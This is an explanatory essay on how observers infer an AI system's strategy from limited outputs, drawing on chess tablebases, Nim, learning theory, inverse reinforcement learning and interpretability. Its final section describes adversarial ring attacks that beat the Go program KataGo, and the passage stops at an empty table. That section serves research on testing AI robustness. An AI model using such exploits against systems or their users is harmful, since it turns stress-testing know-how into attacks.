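# Reconstructing an AI system's strategy from a small sample of its outputs

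## What is being reconstructed, and from what evidence

People who want to know how an artificial intelligence system works often have to rely on a small sample of its output. The system may have played millions of games or printed a proof that would take years to read, but observers look at a few dozen moves or pages and describe the method they think produced the rest. This kind of inference is older than modern machine learning, and one of the clearest early cases comes from chess.

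In 1977, at a conference in Toronto, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories showed a program for a single chess ending, king and queen against king and rook. Nobody had a complete set of rules for playing this ending. *Human Window on the World* (Donald Michie, 1985) describes how Thompson instead had the machine work backwards through all four million possible positions and store the best moves in a giant look-up table.

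The side with the queen normally wins this ending. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen's side against the table. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had fifty moves to give mate or win the rook. According to the encyclopedia article *Computer chess*, he agreed to a draw after forty-five, when he was still seventeen moves from checkmate and could not win the rook in the remaining five. He studied the ending and came back a week later to play from a different position, which the queen can win in thirty moves. He took the rook on the fiftieth. In *Browne v Belle*, the chess blogger DavidMMIX singles out the last sixteen moves of that game, in which Browne repeatedly brought about zugzwang, a position where a player would be fine if he did not have to move.

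Browne had clearly learned something in that week, but the extra twenty moves he needed show that he hadn't learned the contents of the table.

An *output* is anything the system produces that an observer can record, such as a move, an answer, a written reasoning step or a proof. The *policy* is the complete rule that assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in every situation s. Thompson's table is a policy for one ending, written out in full. A *strategy* is a general pattern in the policy that would let someone predict actions without looking each one up. A policy may not have a pattern simple enough to be useful. An *account* is a statement of the strategy that is short enough for a person to use, and "squeeze the rook with repeated zugzwang" would be part of one. The *sample* is the set of outputs that someone examined, out of all those the system has produced or could produce.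 Browne's first game showed him about forty-five defensive moves from a table of four million entries.

### Three claims of rising strength

Two people can give an identical account of an AI system's strategy but make claims of very different strength for it. The weakest claim is that the account predicts the outputs typical of ordinary use. The evidence for this claim is a sample from ordinary use, with a *selection rule* (the procedure by which outputs entered the sample) that does not favour any kind of output. The account should then be checked with a *held-out test*, which uses outputs that nobody used in forming it.

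A bigger claim is that the account also predicts outputs in situations that are rare or that no observer has yet seen. Success on typical cases is limited evidence for this claim. Tables like Thompson's, which chess players call endgame tablebases, now exist for much larger endings, and the chess server Lichess hosts a partial one for positions with eight pieces. It holds about 1.3% of all such positions, but Lichess estimates that these include about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in practical games. An account that fitted this table perfectly would therefore be right in about half of practical cases, but that would not show whether it was right in the remaining positions, which are nearly 99% of the total.

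The masters who played Thompson's database ran into this gap. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* recalls a tournament in New Jersey where top players were challenged to win with a queen against the computer's rook. They called it quite easy, then failed repeatedly against its optimal defence. They had presumably learned how a rook defends from human opponents, and what they learned was probably good enough against humans. Supporting a claim about rare situations requires either outputs collected in those situations or a reason from outside the sample to think that the pattern carries over.

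Both of these are claims for a *behavioural account*, one put forward only to predict outputs. A *process account* adds a claim about how the system computes them. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) gives an example of why the addition matters. It concerns CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. Researchers found that CLIP would classify a picture of an apple as a phone if they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on the apple. Ordinary reliability testing had given no warning of this. Highlighting the label as the part of the image that drove the answer does not help much either, since that leaves open why CLIP relied on the label and not on the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found units that responded both to images and to written text, which made the mistake easy to explain and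 predict.

Kästner and Crook conclude that explanations of single outputs, however many, do not add up to knowledge of how a system works as a whole. They argue that researchers have to find the system's working parts and test them by intervention. CLIP is a favourable example for their case because examining its internals led to better predictions. Such knowledge does not always improve prediction. Anyone can know completely how an endgame tablebase works, but that knowledge hardly helps a player at the board.

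### Building a table backwards from checkmate

Building a tablebase starts with listing every position with a given set of pieces. The list is short for king and queen against a lone king. Because of the board's symmetry, only ten squares need to be considered for the lone king. For each of these, the other king has at most 60 squares and the queen has 62, so there are at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements. Several hundred of these are illegal or mirror images of others.

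Next the program marks every position in which the defender is already in checkmate. Then it finds each position where the attacker, to move, can reach a marked position. After that come the positions where the defender is to move and every legal move leads to a position that the attacker has already won. The program repeats these last two steps until a pass adds nothing new. If D(p) is the number of single moves from position p to mate, the rule is:

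- D(p) = 0 if the defender is in checkmate;
- D(p) = 1 + the smallest D(q) among the won positions q that the attacker can move to, if the attacker is to move;
- D(p) = 1 + the largest D(q) among the positions q that the defender can move to, if the defender is to move and all of those positions are lost.

In one textbook position, White plays the king to c6. Black then has two legal moves, king to b8 and king to d8, and the queen mates immediately after either. So the position after White's king move gets the value 2, and the one before it gets 3. If the other side can also win, the builders repeat the procedure for that side, and any position left unmarked is a draw. Captures and promotions lead into tables for other sets of pieces, so the builders start with few pieces and work up to many.

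The finished table holds a result for each position (win, draw or loss) and usually a distance, but no reasons. The builder chooses how to measure the distance. Some tables count moves to checkmate, and others count moves to the next capture, promotion or mate. In one position, White can either capture a rook and mate on the third move, or give check and mate on the second. A program that follows the first kind of table gives the check, and one that follows the second kind takes the rook. An onlooker who saw only the capture might well conclude that the program "grabs material when it can", when the capture actually resulted from how the table measures distance.

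The tables grow very fast. The sizes below are for the compact Syzygy format, which counts moves to the next capture or pawn move.

| Pieces, kings included | Positions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 1 GB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 (unfinished) | 38 quadrillion | about 2,000 TB (estimate) |

In 2012, a team at Moscow State University computed a table of all seven-piece chess endings with their distances to checkmate. The table takes up 140 TB. Anyone can look up any entry, but reading every position at one per second would take about 13 million years, so a person can inspect only a tiny fraction of the table.

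The few paragraphs above describe the whole method that generates all this. But that description is not an account in the sense defined earlier, because a person can use it to predict the next move only by carrying out the computation.

### What experts got out of the tables

The clearest gain for chess players was the correction of mistaken verdicts. In 1851 the analysts Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz proposed that a knight could hold a draw against two bishops by setting up a fortress, a defensive formation that the attacker cannot break. That opinion stood until 1983, when Thompson computed the ending and found that the bishops generally win. Winning the knight or giving mate can take 66 moves, and reaching mate can take 78. John Roycroft, who ran the endgame magazine *EG* and liked to call such a table an "oracle database", published on the result that year and again in 1988. Also in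 1988, the world chess federation extended the fifty-move limit to seventy-five for this ending and several others, but it dropped the exceptions four years later.

The findings that the bishops win, and that winning may take as many as 66 moves, overturned more than a century of theory. They are also about the least detailed account one can have, because someone who knows only these two facts still has no idea which move to play first.

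The English grandmaster John Nunn went further than anyone in turning endgame tables into advice. Between 1992 and 1995 he published three books, on rook endings, pawnless endings and minor-piece endings, which covered more than twenty of the endings Thompson had computed. He ended the last book confident that explanations of endgames in more human-friendly terms would keep coming. The tables also helped composers of endgame studies, which are positions with a set task such as "White to play and win". Elkies (2001) counts this among the particularly significant contributions of Thompson's work. The tables showed that some published studies were unsound. In one by Erik Pogosyants, the intended solution ends with castling and mate, but an ordinary pawn move also wins. Composers could also search the tables for rare positions, such as those in which having to move is a disadvantage for either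 side.

People learned much less from longer wins, though nobody disputes that the moves are correct. In one six-piece ending, rook and knight against two knights, perfect play can take 262 moves to mate. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through such wins and reported that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. The longest win in a seven-piece ending takes 549 moves.

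Michie generalized this into an argument about what people can understand. A program can play an ending perfectly from an enormous table with almost no calculation, or from a few rules with an enormous amount of calculation. People can do neither. They remember a moderate number of patterns and calculate a few moves ahead, so they can only follow solutions between the two extremes, in the region Michie called the human window. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* treats the idea as a trade-off between time and memory, with chess endgames as the test case. A solution can be entirely correct and still fall outside the window, so correctness is not evidence that people can understand it.

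Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, notes that machine learning aims at information that is more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper or faster to deliver, and adds the requirement that users can understand it. In an article on expert systems (programs that stand in for a human specialist), he says that software that makes good decisions but offers no reasons an expert can relate to is not an expert system, though it may be a very valuable product.

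Browne's second game and Nunn's books count against a strong reading of Michie's argument. A week after his first game, Browne could beat the same table. This fits Kästner and Crook's definition of opacity as a lack of knowledge about the elements of a system that matter for somebody's purposes, which makes opacity depend on the person, the purpose and the date. People turned out to be able to learn to win queen against rook within fifty moves, but that does not mean they can learn to play it as the table does. Michie's argument still supports the weaker claim that a correct policy need not have a short account, and the 262-move wins are a plausible example of one that doesn't.

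### Unreadable solutions and missing ones

In all these chess examples, anyone could consult the whole solution. Often the whole solution is not available, and a single result about checkers (draughts on the 8 × 8 board) includes both situations.

Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and the computation had run since 1989, with a break in the late 1990s. Working backwards, the team computed the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion positions, and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes. Another program worked forwards from the start of the game. It kept a tree of moves and best replies and passed positions from it to other programs, which searched onwards until they had a proven result.

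The team did not save most of this forward search. The stored part of the proof tree has about 10⁷ positions, each of which stands for a further search of about 10⁷ positions, or about 10¹⁴ in total. Saving every line until it entered the endgame database would have taken many tens of terabytes, more storage than the team had. When a user follows a line of play past the edge of the stored tree, the program runs the search again, which takes about two minutes.

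The proof also does not cover the whole game. Schaeffer and colleagues found what they call a weak solution, which gives the result from the starting position and a strategy that achieves it. A strong solution would give the result of every position that can arise. They needed to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings, since the others were duplicates or could not affect the outcome. If an opponent blunders, the tree guarantees at least a draw but does not necessarily show how to win. The team also compared the main lines with published human analysis and found no errors on the computer's side. They rightly call this evidence anecdotal, since people had already studied the main lines most.

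The ten-piece database is available but too large for a person to read, while the search beneath the stored tree is mostly missing. Both make it hard to see how the machine works, but they call for different remedies. With the database, the only limit is human attention. An observer can draw entries at random or request all positions of some kind, and a computer can test any precisely stated rule against all 39 trillion entries and list the exceptions. Formal proofs that run to millions of lines are similar, since a machine can check every step.

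Where the reasoning is missing, more time and computing power help only if someone can produce the records or run the process again. This is possible for checkers, where two minutes of searching restores what the team discarded. It is usually not possible for outsiders studying a language model whose developer withholds some or all of its written reasoning. Their sample is then whatever the developer chose to publish, and they may not know how it was selected.

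## Why different strategies can produce the same sample

The checkers team could rerun its discarded searches, and anyone can look up a tablebase entry. But even with many correct outputs, an observer may find that several strategies fit them all. One more output would sometimes distinguish between these strategies, but in other cases no output ever will. The game of Nim is small enough to show both cases in full.

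### Nim with three heaps

Two players take turns removing matches from three heaps. On each turn, a player takes one or more matches from a single heap, and whoever takes the last match wins. Bouton (1901), in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, named the game and gave a complete strategy for playing it.

The rule uses binary numbers, in which the columns stand for ones, twos, fours and so on. The player writes the three heap sizes in binary, one under another, and counts the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise the player to move can win. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the fours column has two 1s, the twos column has one and the ones column has two. Because the twos column has an odd number, the player to move can win by taking two matches from the heap of 3. That leaves 1, 4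 and 5 (001, 100 and 101), and every column is even.

The proof has two steps. From an all-even position, any move changes just one heap, so at least one column becomes odd. From a position with an odd column, a player can make every column even by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping that heap's digit in every odd column. The leftmost digit to change goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. The empty table is also all even, so a player who keeps restoring even columns will take the last match.

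Suppose a program plays perfectly, and an observer tries to work out its strategy from the positions it leaves for its opponent. There are 35 positions with three heaps of different sizes from 1 to 7, and only seven are lost for the player to move: 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356.

An observer who has seen 123, 145 and 246 will probably notice that the largest heap equals the sum of the other two. This holds for every one of the seven positions except 356, where 3 + 5 is 8, not 6. If the observer sees three of the seven at random, the chance of missing 356, and so having no evidence against the false rule, is 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 4/7.

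The sum rule also looks more accurate when the heaps are small. The Aperiodical's *Bouton numbers* recounts that Bouton called the positions a player should leave "safe combinations" and listed 35 with every heap below 16. The sum rule fits 25 of those, but only about 16% of the safe combinations with heaps of up to 1,023 matches.

Winnable positions are evidence too. If the sum rule were right, 134 would be lost for the player to move, but that player can win by cutting the 4 to a 2. The positions 156 and 235 refute the rule in the same way. Without negative examples like these, some false rules would fit any amount of data. For example, the total number of matches is even in all seven lost positions, so an observer who had seen only those could conclude that every position with an even total is lost. But the total is also even in twelve of the winnable positions, including 134, where it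 is 8.

A rule for these 35 positions has to mark each one as lost or winnable. Seeing all seven lost positions settles seven of the marks and leaves 28 open, so 2²⁸ rules, or about 268 million, still fit. Almost all of them are arbitrary lists that nobody would propose. The observer narrows them down mainly by judging which rules are plausible, and that judgment doesn't come from the sample.

A different program could store a move for each of the 35 positions and look it up. If its table is correct, it makes the same moves as the program that counts columns. The two are then *behaviourally equivalent*, meaning they give the same output in every situation. A behavioural account can ignore the difference between them. But moves alone can't support a process account that says the program counts columns, even if the observer sees the move for every position. Response time or memory use might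 show that the program uses a table.

### Pressing the buttons of an unknown machine

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore considered an observer who can press a machine's buttons and read its display but can't open it. The machine has a finite number of internal states. Each button press can change the state, and the display depends only on the current state. Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify such a machine if the observer knows nothing else about it, because there is always a different machine that would give the same results in that experiment and different results in some other one.

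Suppose the experiment took 500 presses. Someone could build a second machine that contains a copy of the first and a counter, and that behaves exactly like the first until press 501, when it shows something else. The observer can't tell which of the two is behind the panel. A longer experiment doesn't help, because someone could set the counter to run longer.

Even a very simple machine, such as a combination lock, can be hard to identify from its outputs. Suppose a lock opens whenever the last four digits pressed match its code. It needs only five states, one for each number of code digits matched so far, from zero to four. A dummy lock has the same keypad but never opens. An observer who has tried 5,000 of the 10,000 possible codes without success can't tell the real lock from the dummy. Trying every code takes at least 10,003 key presses.

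If two machines with at most *n* states each behave differently, some sequence of fewer than 2*n* presses will reveal the difference. An observer who knows this limit and can reset the machine could therefore determine its behavior by trying every sequence of 2*n* − 1 presses. This may still be impractical, since with five states and ten keys there are a billion sequences of nine presses. The limit also has to come from outside the experiment, for example from someone who knows how much memory the machine has, because no series of presses can rule out a counter inside it.

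### Learning with and without a teacher

Moore's observer chooses the experiments, but many observers of AI systems don't choose which outputs they see. E. Mark Gold studied an extreme version of their problem in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). A learner sees the members of an unknown set one at a time and guesses the set after each. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually settle permanently on the right set. Gold showed that any learner who sees only members and succeeds on every finite set must fail on every infinite set.

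The proof shows that any learner who succeeds on the finite sets can fail on the infinite set. It constructs a sequence of examples that repeats a few members of the infinite set until the learner guesses that these are the whole set. The learner must eventually guess this, because they might be the whole set. The sequence then adds another member and repeats until the learner guesses the slightly larger set. Continued forever, this procedure shows the learner every member of the infinite set, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles.

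Negative examples remove the difficulty if the learner has a list of candidates that includes the right one and can check each candidate against the examples. The learner always guesses the first candidate that fits every example so far. The examples eventually rule out every wrong candidate listed before the right one, so the guess stops changing, though the learner may never know that it has stopped.

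Gold's result applies to the Nim observer who sees only the positions the program leaves, at least when heaps can be any size. It applies less directly to someone with a full record of play. If a program turns 134 into 123, the record also shows that it didn't treat 134 as lost. Each recorded choice rules out policies that would have chosen differently in that situation, and Gold's learner doesn't have this information.

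A helpful teacher can make learning much faster. Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns's *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995) measures how much faster with the *teaching dimension*. Suppose the teacher and learner agree on a list of candidate rules. For each rule, there is a minimum number of labelled examples needed to eliminate all the other rules on the list. The teaching dimension is the largest of these minimums.

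Suppose a game program resigns once it falls behind by some fixed number of points. A learner who knows this rule but not the number needs only two examples. If the number is 30, the teacher can show that the program plays on when it is 29 points behind and resigns when it is 30 behind. Two examples are enough whether the threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 100 or from 1 to a million.

Now suppose the program never resigns, and under each rival rule it resigns at exactly one deficit between 1 and 100 points. The teacher has to show the program playing on at all 100 deficits. If the teacher leaves out 63, the learner can't exclude a program that resigns only when it is 63 points behind. If the rivals were threshold rules, one game in which the program plays on when it is 100 points behind would be enough. So the number of examples someone needs to support "it never does this" depends on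 which exceptions they consider possible.

### Inferring goals and beliefs

People often describe a strategy in terms of goals. If they say that a program "wants" to trade queens, they expect it to do so in new positions too. Researchers try to do this systematically with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. A reward function R assigns a number to each step, and an optimal agent maximizes the expected sum of these numbers, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a large set of reward functions can explain the same policy. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. They suggest preferring rewards under which the observed policy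 beats its alternatives by as much as possible, but only as a natural heuristic.

Other ambiguities survive this remedy. Give every situation s an arbitrary bounded number Φ(s) and define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the situation that follows action a. In the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, part of each added term cancels part of the next, so the total changes only by −Φ of the starting situation. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

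The ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the exact probability of every action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the central result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who obtained it for models of economic choice. It concerns agents that are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. In a fixed environment with a fixed discount factor, rewards that produce the same choice probabilities differ only by a function of the situation like Φ.

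*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the surviving rewards, which all lead to the same behaviour in the original environment, can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. One reason is that behaviour depends on the average reward of an action and doesn't reveal how that reward is spread over the possible consequences. Suppose pressing a button leads to A or B with equal probability, and not pressing it is worth 0. An agent that presses the button may value A and B at 1 each, at 1,001 and −999, or at −999 and 1,001. All three pairs average 1. If the probability of A rises to 51%, the averages become 1, 21 and −19, and an agent with the third pair of values stops pressing.

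Skalse and Abate prove this for the standard models of how an agent's behaviour relates to its reward. If the probabilities of what follows an action change in even one situation, the rewards that fitted the old behaviour can be as far apart as the paper's measure of distance allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. These are worst cases, and an observer who knows that no single outcome matters that much to the agent can discard the extreme candidates. Observing the same agent in several environments also narrows the range.

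This all assumes the observer knows how good the agent is at pursuing its goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It splits a policy π into a reward R and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, including any mistakes. A pair fits if p(R) = π. Any reward can be part of a fitting pair, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. The perfect Nim program might have the goal of winning and be good at it, have the goal of losing and always choose the move that serves this goal worst, or have no goal and follow a fixed habit.

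Choosing the simplest explanation can't separate a goal from its reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair of planner and reward. Every pair that fits contains enough information to produce π, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π itself. The pair "no goal, always do π" adds only a few instructions to that description, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be. The pair with the opposite goal is barely longer than the original, because it adds only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner.

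They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than these odd ones, because it has to include how strong each human bias is. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is a conjecture. The earlier argument assumes that the programming language can express operations like "reverse the sign" briefly, as most languages can.

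An observer can still predict what the agent will do, because all these pairs produce the same policy. The ambiguity matters when someone acts on the inferred goal, for example by building a second system to help achieve it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions are easy to defend for a Nim program, because people who write game programs generally want them to win, but much harder to defend for a person or for an AI system whose training may have produced unintended goals.

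Systems with the same goal but different beliefs can also produce the same sample. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average outcome. The observer knows exactly how often each treatment occurs with each combination of blood pressure and outcome. The system must then treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the world that the system might have learned both fit all the earlier data. In one model, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of these new patients and the second in 80%. In the other, the first succeeds in 80% and the second in 40%. The observer therefore can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

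Bellot and colleagues also work out when an observer can rule something out. The general formula simplifies if the system has no other information about the patient and outcomes are either good or bad. The observer can then exclude treatment 0 in the new patients if

P₁(good outcome, new level) + P₀(bad outcome, new level) > 1

where P₁ and P₀ are the frequencies in the earlier data under treatments 1 and 0. In their example the sum is 0.4 + 0.2, so the observer can't exclude treatment 0. But suppose that 90% of the earlier patients already had the new blood pressure level, and the two frequencies were 0.8 and 0.6. Then treatment 1 must work for at least 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for at most 40%, whatever happens with the remaining tenth. A system that knows the effects of its treatments and picks the best one won't choose treatment 0. The guarantee depends on the new condition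 having been common in the old data, and on the system being as competent as the observer assumes.

### Opening up the network

Researchers can often inspect a neural network's computation directly, which should help them explain the process behind its outputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this inspection leads to a single explanation, using networks small enough for a computer to search exhaustively.

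The researchers trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR is also the winning rule for the smallest version of Nim, with two heaps of at most one match each. They then searched for explanations in two ways. The first search started with *circuits*, which are parts of the network that reproduce its answers when the rest is removed. For each circuit, a program looked for ways of reading the neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. The second search started with logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could stand for each formula's intermediate steps. A match counted only if copying a neuron's value from one run into another changed the output as the formula implied.

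The first search found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 possible readings each, or 45,543 in total. In the second search, the team tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect ways to place them in the network, including at least one for each formula.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the formula search. The circuit search never found exactly one explanation for a network, and the formula search did so for fewer than 2% of networks. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s, and found 3,209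 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts probably overstate the disagreement. The team lists detailed results for one XOR network, where four of the 56 formulas they tried fit. Two of these, "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same two neurons and differ only in which state of a neuron counts as true, so many readers would call them one algorithm. In the same list, either of two neurons can serve as the "A or B" step, which may simply mean that the network computes the step twice.

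Other conflicts are closer to the Nim example. In one circuit, a neuron receives signals from two others. Under one set of readings, the first signal is on unless both of the circuit's inputs are 1, and the second is on only when both are 0. In some readings, the receiving neuron is an OR gate, and in others it copies the first signal. The two interpretations would predict different outputs only if the second signal were on while the first was off, which never happens in normal operation. An experimenter could force that combination and see what the neuron does, but the circuit search required readings to fit only ordinary runs.

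Stricter tests would remove some of the surplus explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest several such tests, including a requirement to justify leaving any part of the network out of an explanation. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from the tiny networks they tested, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

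### Does an account have to be unique?

One reply to these results is that an account can be useful even if other accounts also fit. Méloux and colleagues, who take this position seriously, point out that classical mechanics has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different basic entities but make the same predictions. A user who only wants to predict or control a system can use any account that allows this.

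The reply is right about the two Nim programs if the user only cares about moves, but not if they want to know what happens when something breaks. One damaged entry in the lookup table spoils the program's play in one position, while a fault in how the other program counts the twos column could spoil its play in many. The two world models of the medical AI are also equally useful until the second drug arrives, when they lead to opposite advice. The user needs all the surviving accounts to agree on the question at hand. To check this, the user has to know at least roughly what the other accounts are, and an observer who stops at the first account that works hasn't looked for them.

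Another reply is that real observers never start from all possible strategies. They know something about the system, and if that knowledge justifies narrowing the candidates, a small sample can be very informative. In the threshold example, two cases are enough to identify one rule out of a million. The Nim observer would need only one position, 134, to decide between the binary rule and the sum rule if those were the only candidates.

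Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested how much a reconstruction depends on what the observer assumes. They chose 12 or 24 situations to show how an agent behaves, and had a simulated observer reconstruct the rest of its policy from them. Some observers inferred a reward and worked out what an agent with that reward would do, while others assumed that the agent acts alike in similar situations. The reconstructions were generally best when the team chose the examples for the kind of observer that received them. A mismatch did no harm in two cases, but made the result much worse in the others. Inferring a reward worked better in a simple grid world, while relying on similar situations predicted more actions correctly in a simulator of HIV treatment.

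A wrong restriction can therefore make an informative sample misleading. Skalse and Abate find little room for error when the aim is to recover how an agent ranks all its possible policies. One common model assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often. An analyst who uses it can misjudge how random the agent's choices are and still recover the ranking, but no other error in the model is safe. If the model instead assumes perfect choices, the analyst can't safely make any error.

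The second reply therefore holds if there is independent support for the restriction, such as knowledge of how someone built or trained the system. A rule's simplicity or familiarity is weaker support, and in Nim it favors the wrong rule, because most people would think of adding up heaps long before they thought of binary columns. If an observer considers only rules about sums, seeing 356 would show that something is wrong with the list of candidates. But a random sample of three lost positions leaves out 356 four times out of seven, and the observer then has no reason to doubt the sum rule.

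## What a random sample shows about behaviour not yet seen

The Nim observer who misses position 356 can calculate how unlikely that was, because there are only seven lost positions. People who study a working AI system rarely have a comparable list of cases. They have an account of what the system does and a set of outputs that fit it, and they want to know how often the system does something else. If the outputs are a random sample, simple arithmetic gives part of the answer.

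### When the behaviour never appears

Suppose a game program resigns in winning positions in a fraction p of its games, and the games are independent of each other. The chance that one game doesn't show this behaviour is 1 − p, so the chance that n games all fail to show it is (1 − p)ⁿ. An observer who has seen no case can ask how large p could be before such a clean sample would be surprising. By the usual convention, an event is surprising if its chance is below 5%, which gives the equation

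(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 300 clean games, the bound is 3/300, or 1% (the exact solution is 0.99%). A program that resigned won games at that rate would still have about a one in twenty chance of playing 300 games without resigning a won one. Over a million games, it would resign nearly 10,000 won games. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require three million clean games.

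The probability that p is below 1% also depends on how plausible higher rates were before anyone looked, so the bound alone doesn't establish that this probability is 95%. A clean sample also reveals little about rates far below the bound. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, since either would almost always produce no cases. Even if an observer finds ten cases in 10,000 outputs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

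### Kinds of behaviour seen only once

The rule of three limits the rate of a single behaviour that the observer named in advance. It doesn't limit the combined rate of all unseen behaviours. If a system has 1,000 equally common kinds of output, a sample of 200 misses at least 800 of them. Each missing kind has a rate of 0.1%, well under the rule's bound of 1.5%, but together they account for at least 80% of the system's future outputs.

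I. J. Good published the Good-Turing estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The observer sorts the n outputs in the sample into kinds and counts the kinds that appear exactly once, N₁. The estimated chance that the next output will be of a new kind is N₁/n.

To see why this works, suppose one of the sampled outputs had come last. It would have been of a kind not yet seen if no other output in the sample was of that kind, which is true of exactly N₁ of the n outputs. In the system with 1,000 kinds, a sample of 200 would contain about 164 kinds seen once, so the estimate would be 82%, which is also the expected share of further outputs that would be of unseen kinds.

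A more typical case might be 200 outputs with 14 kinds seen once. The estimate is then 14/200, so about 7% of future outputs should be of kinds the observer has never seen. The figure is rough, because another sample of 200 could easily have had 10 or 18 kinds seen once. It also doesn't show what the new kinds are, how many there are or whether any of them matters.

### Dependent outputs and arbitrary categories

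Both calculations need independent outputs, and outputs from a single run usually aren't independent. Suppose the 300 clean outputs are moves from six games of 50 moves each, and whether the behaviour occurs depends mainly on the opening. The observer then has closer to six independent observations than to 300. Solving (1 − p)⁶ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 39%.

The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how the observer sorts the outputs. If the observer puts the 14 one-off kinds into a single category called "other", there are no kinds seen once, and the estimate falls from 7% to zero. It rises to 100% if the observer treats every output as its own kind. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the estimate is only useful if the categories distinguish outputs that differ in ways that matter, and an observer may not know which differences matter until a new kind turns up.

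The most serious problem is that future inputs may not resemble the sampled ones. A larger sample doesn't help with this. The Go program KataGo is a severe example of the problem.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo is an open-source program that plays far better than the best humans. Since 2019, enthusiasts and professionals have used it to practise and to analyse their games, so experts have seen a vast number of its moves.

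In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could look up how KataGo's network evaluated any position, but it had no direct access to the network's weights. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker isn't a strong player, and human amateurs beat it. But a Go expert on the team learned the method from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

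As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. One likely reason it survived training is that KataGo learned by playing against itself, and an opponent with the same weakness won't exploit it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested another possible cause, the type of neural network, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained a strong Go program with a different type, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat it too. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause.

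Suppose that ordinary play led to a fatal ring once in 100 million games. An observer who had watched ten million games without seeing one would correctly put the rate below three in ten million. But that bound would not apply against an opponent who steers every game towards a ring, just as the combination lock from the previous section resists random codes but always opens for someone who knows the right one.

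KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning and lost all 50 games in one test against a network from May 2023. But attackers with further training won again. Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The table shows how some of the attackers did. "Search" is the number of steps KataGo uses to look ahead on each move, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64.

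| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
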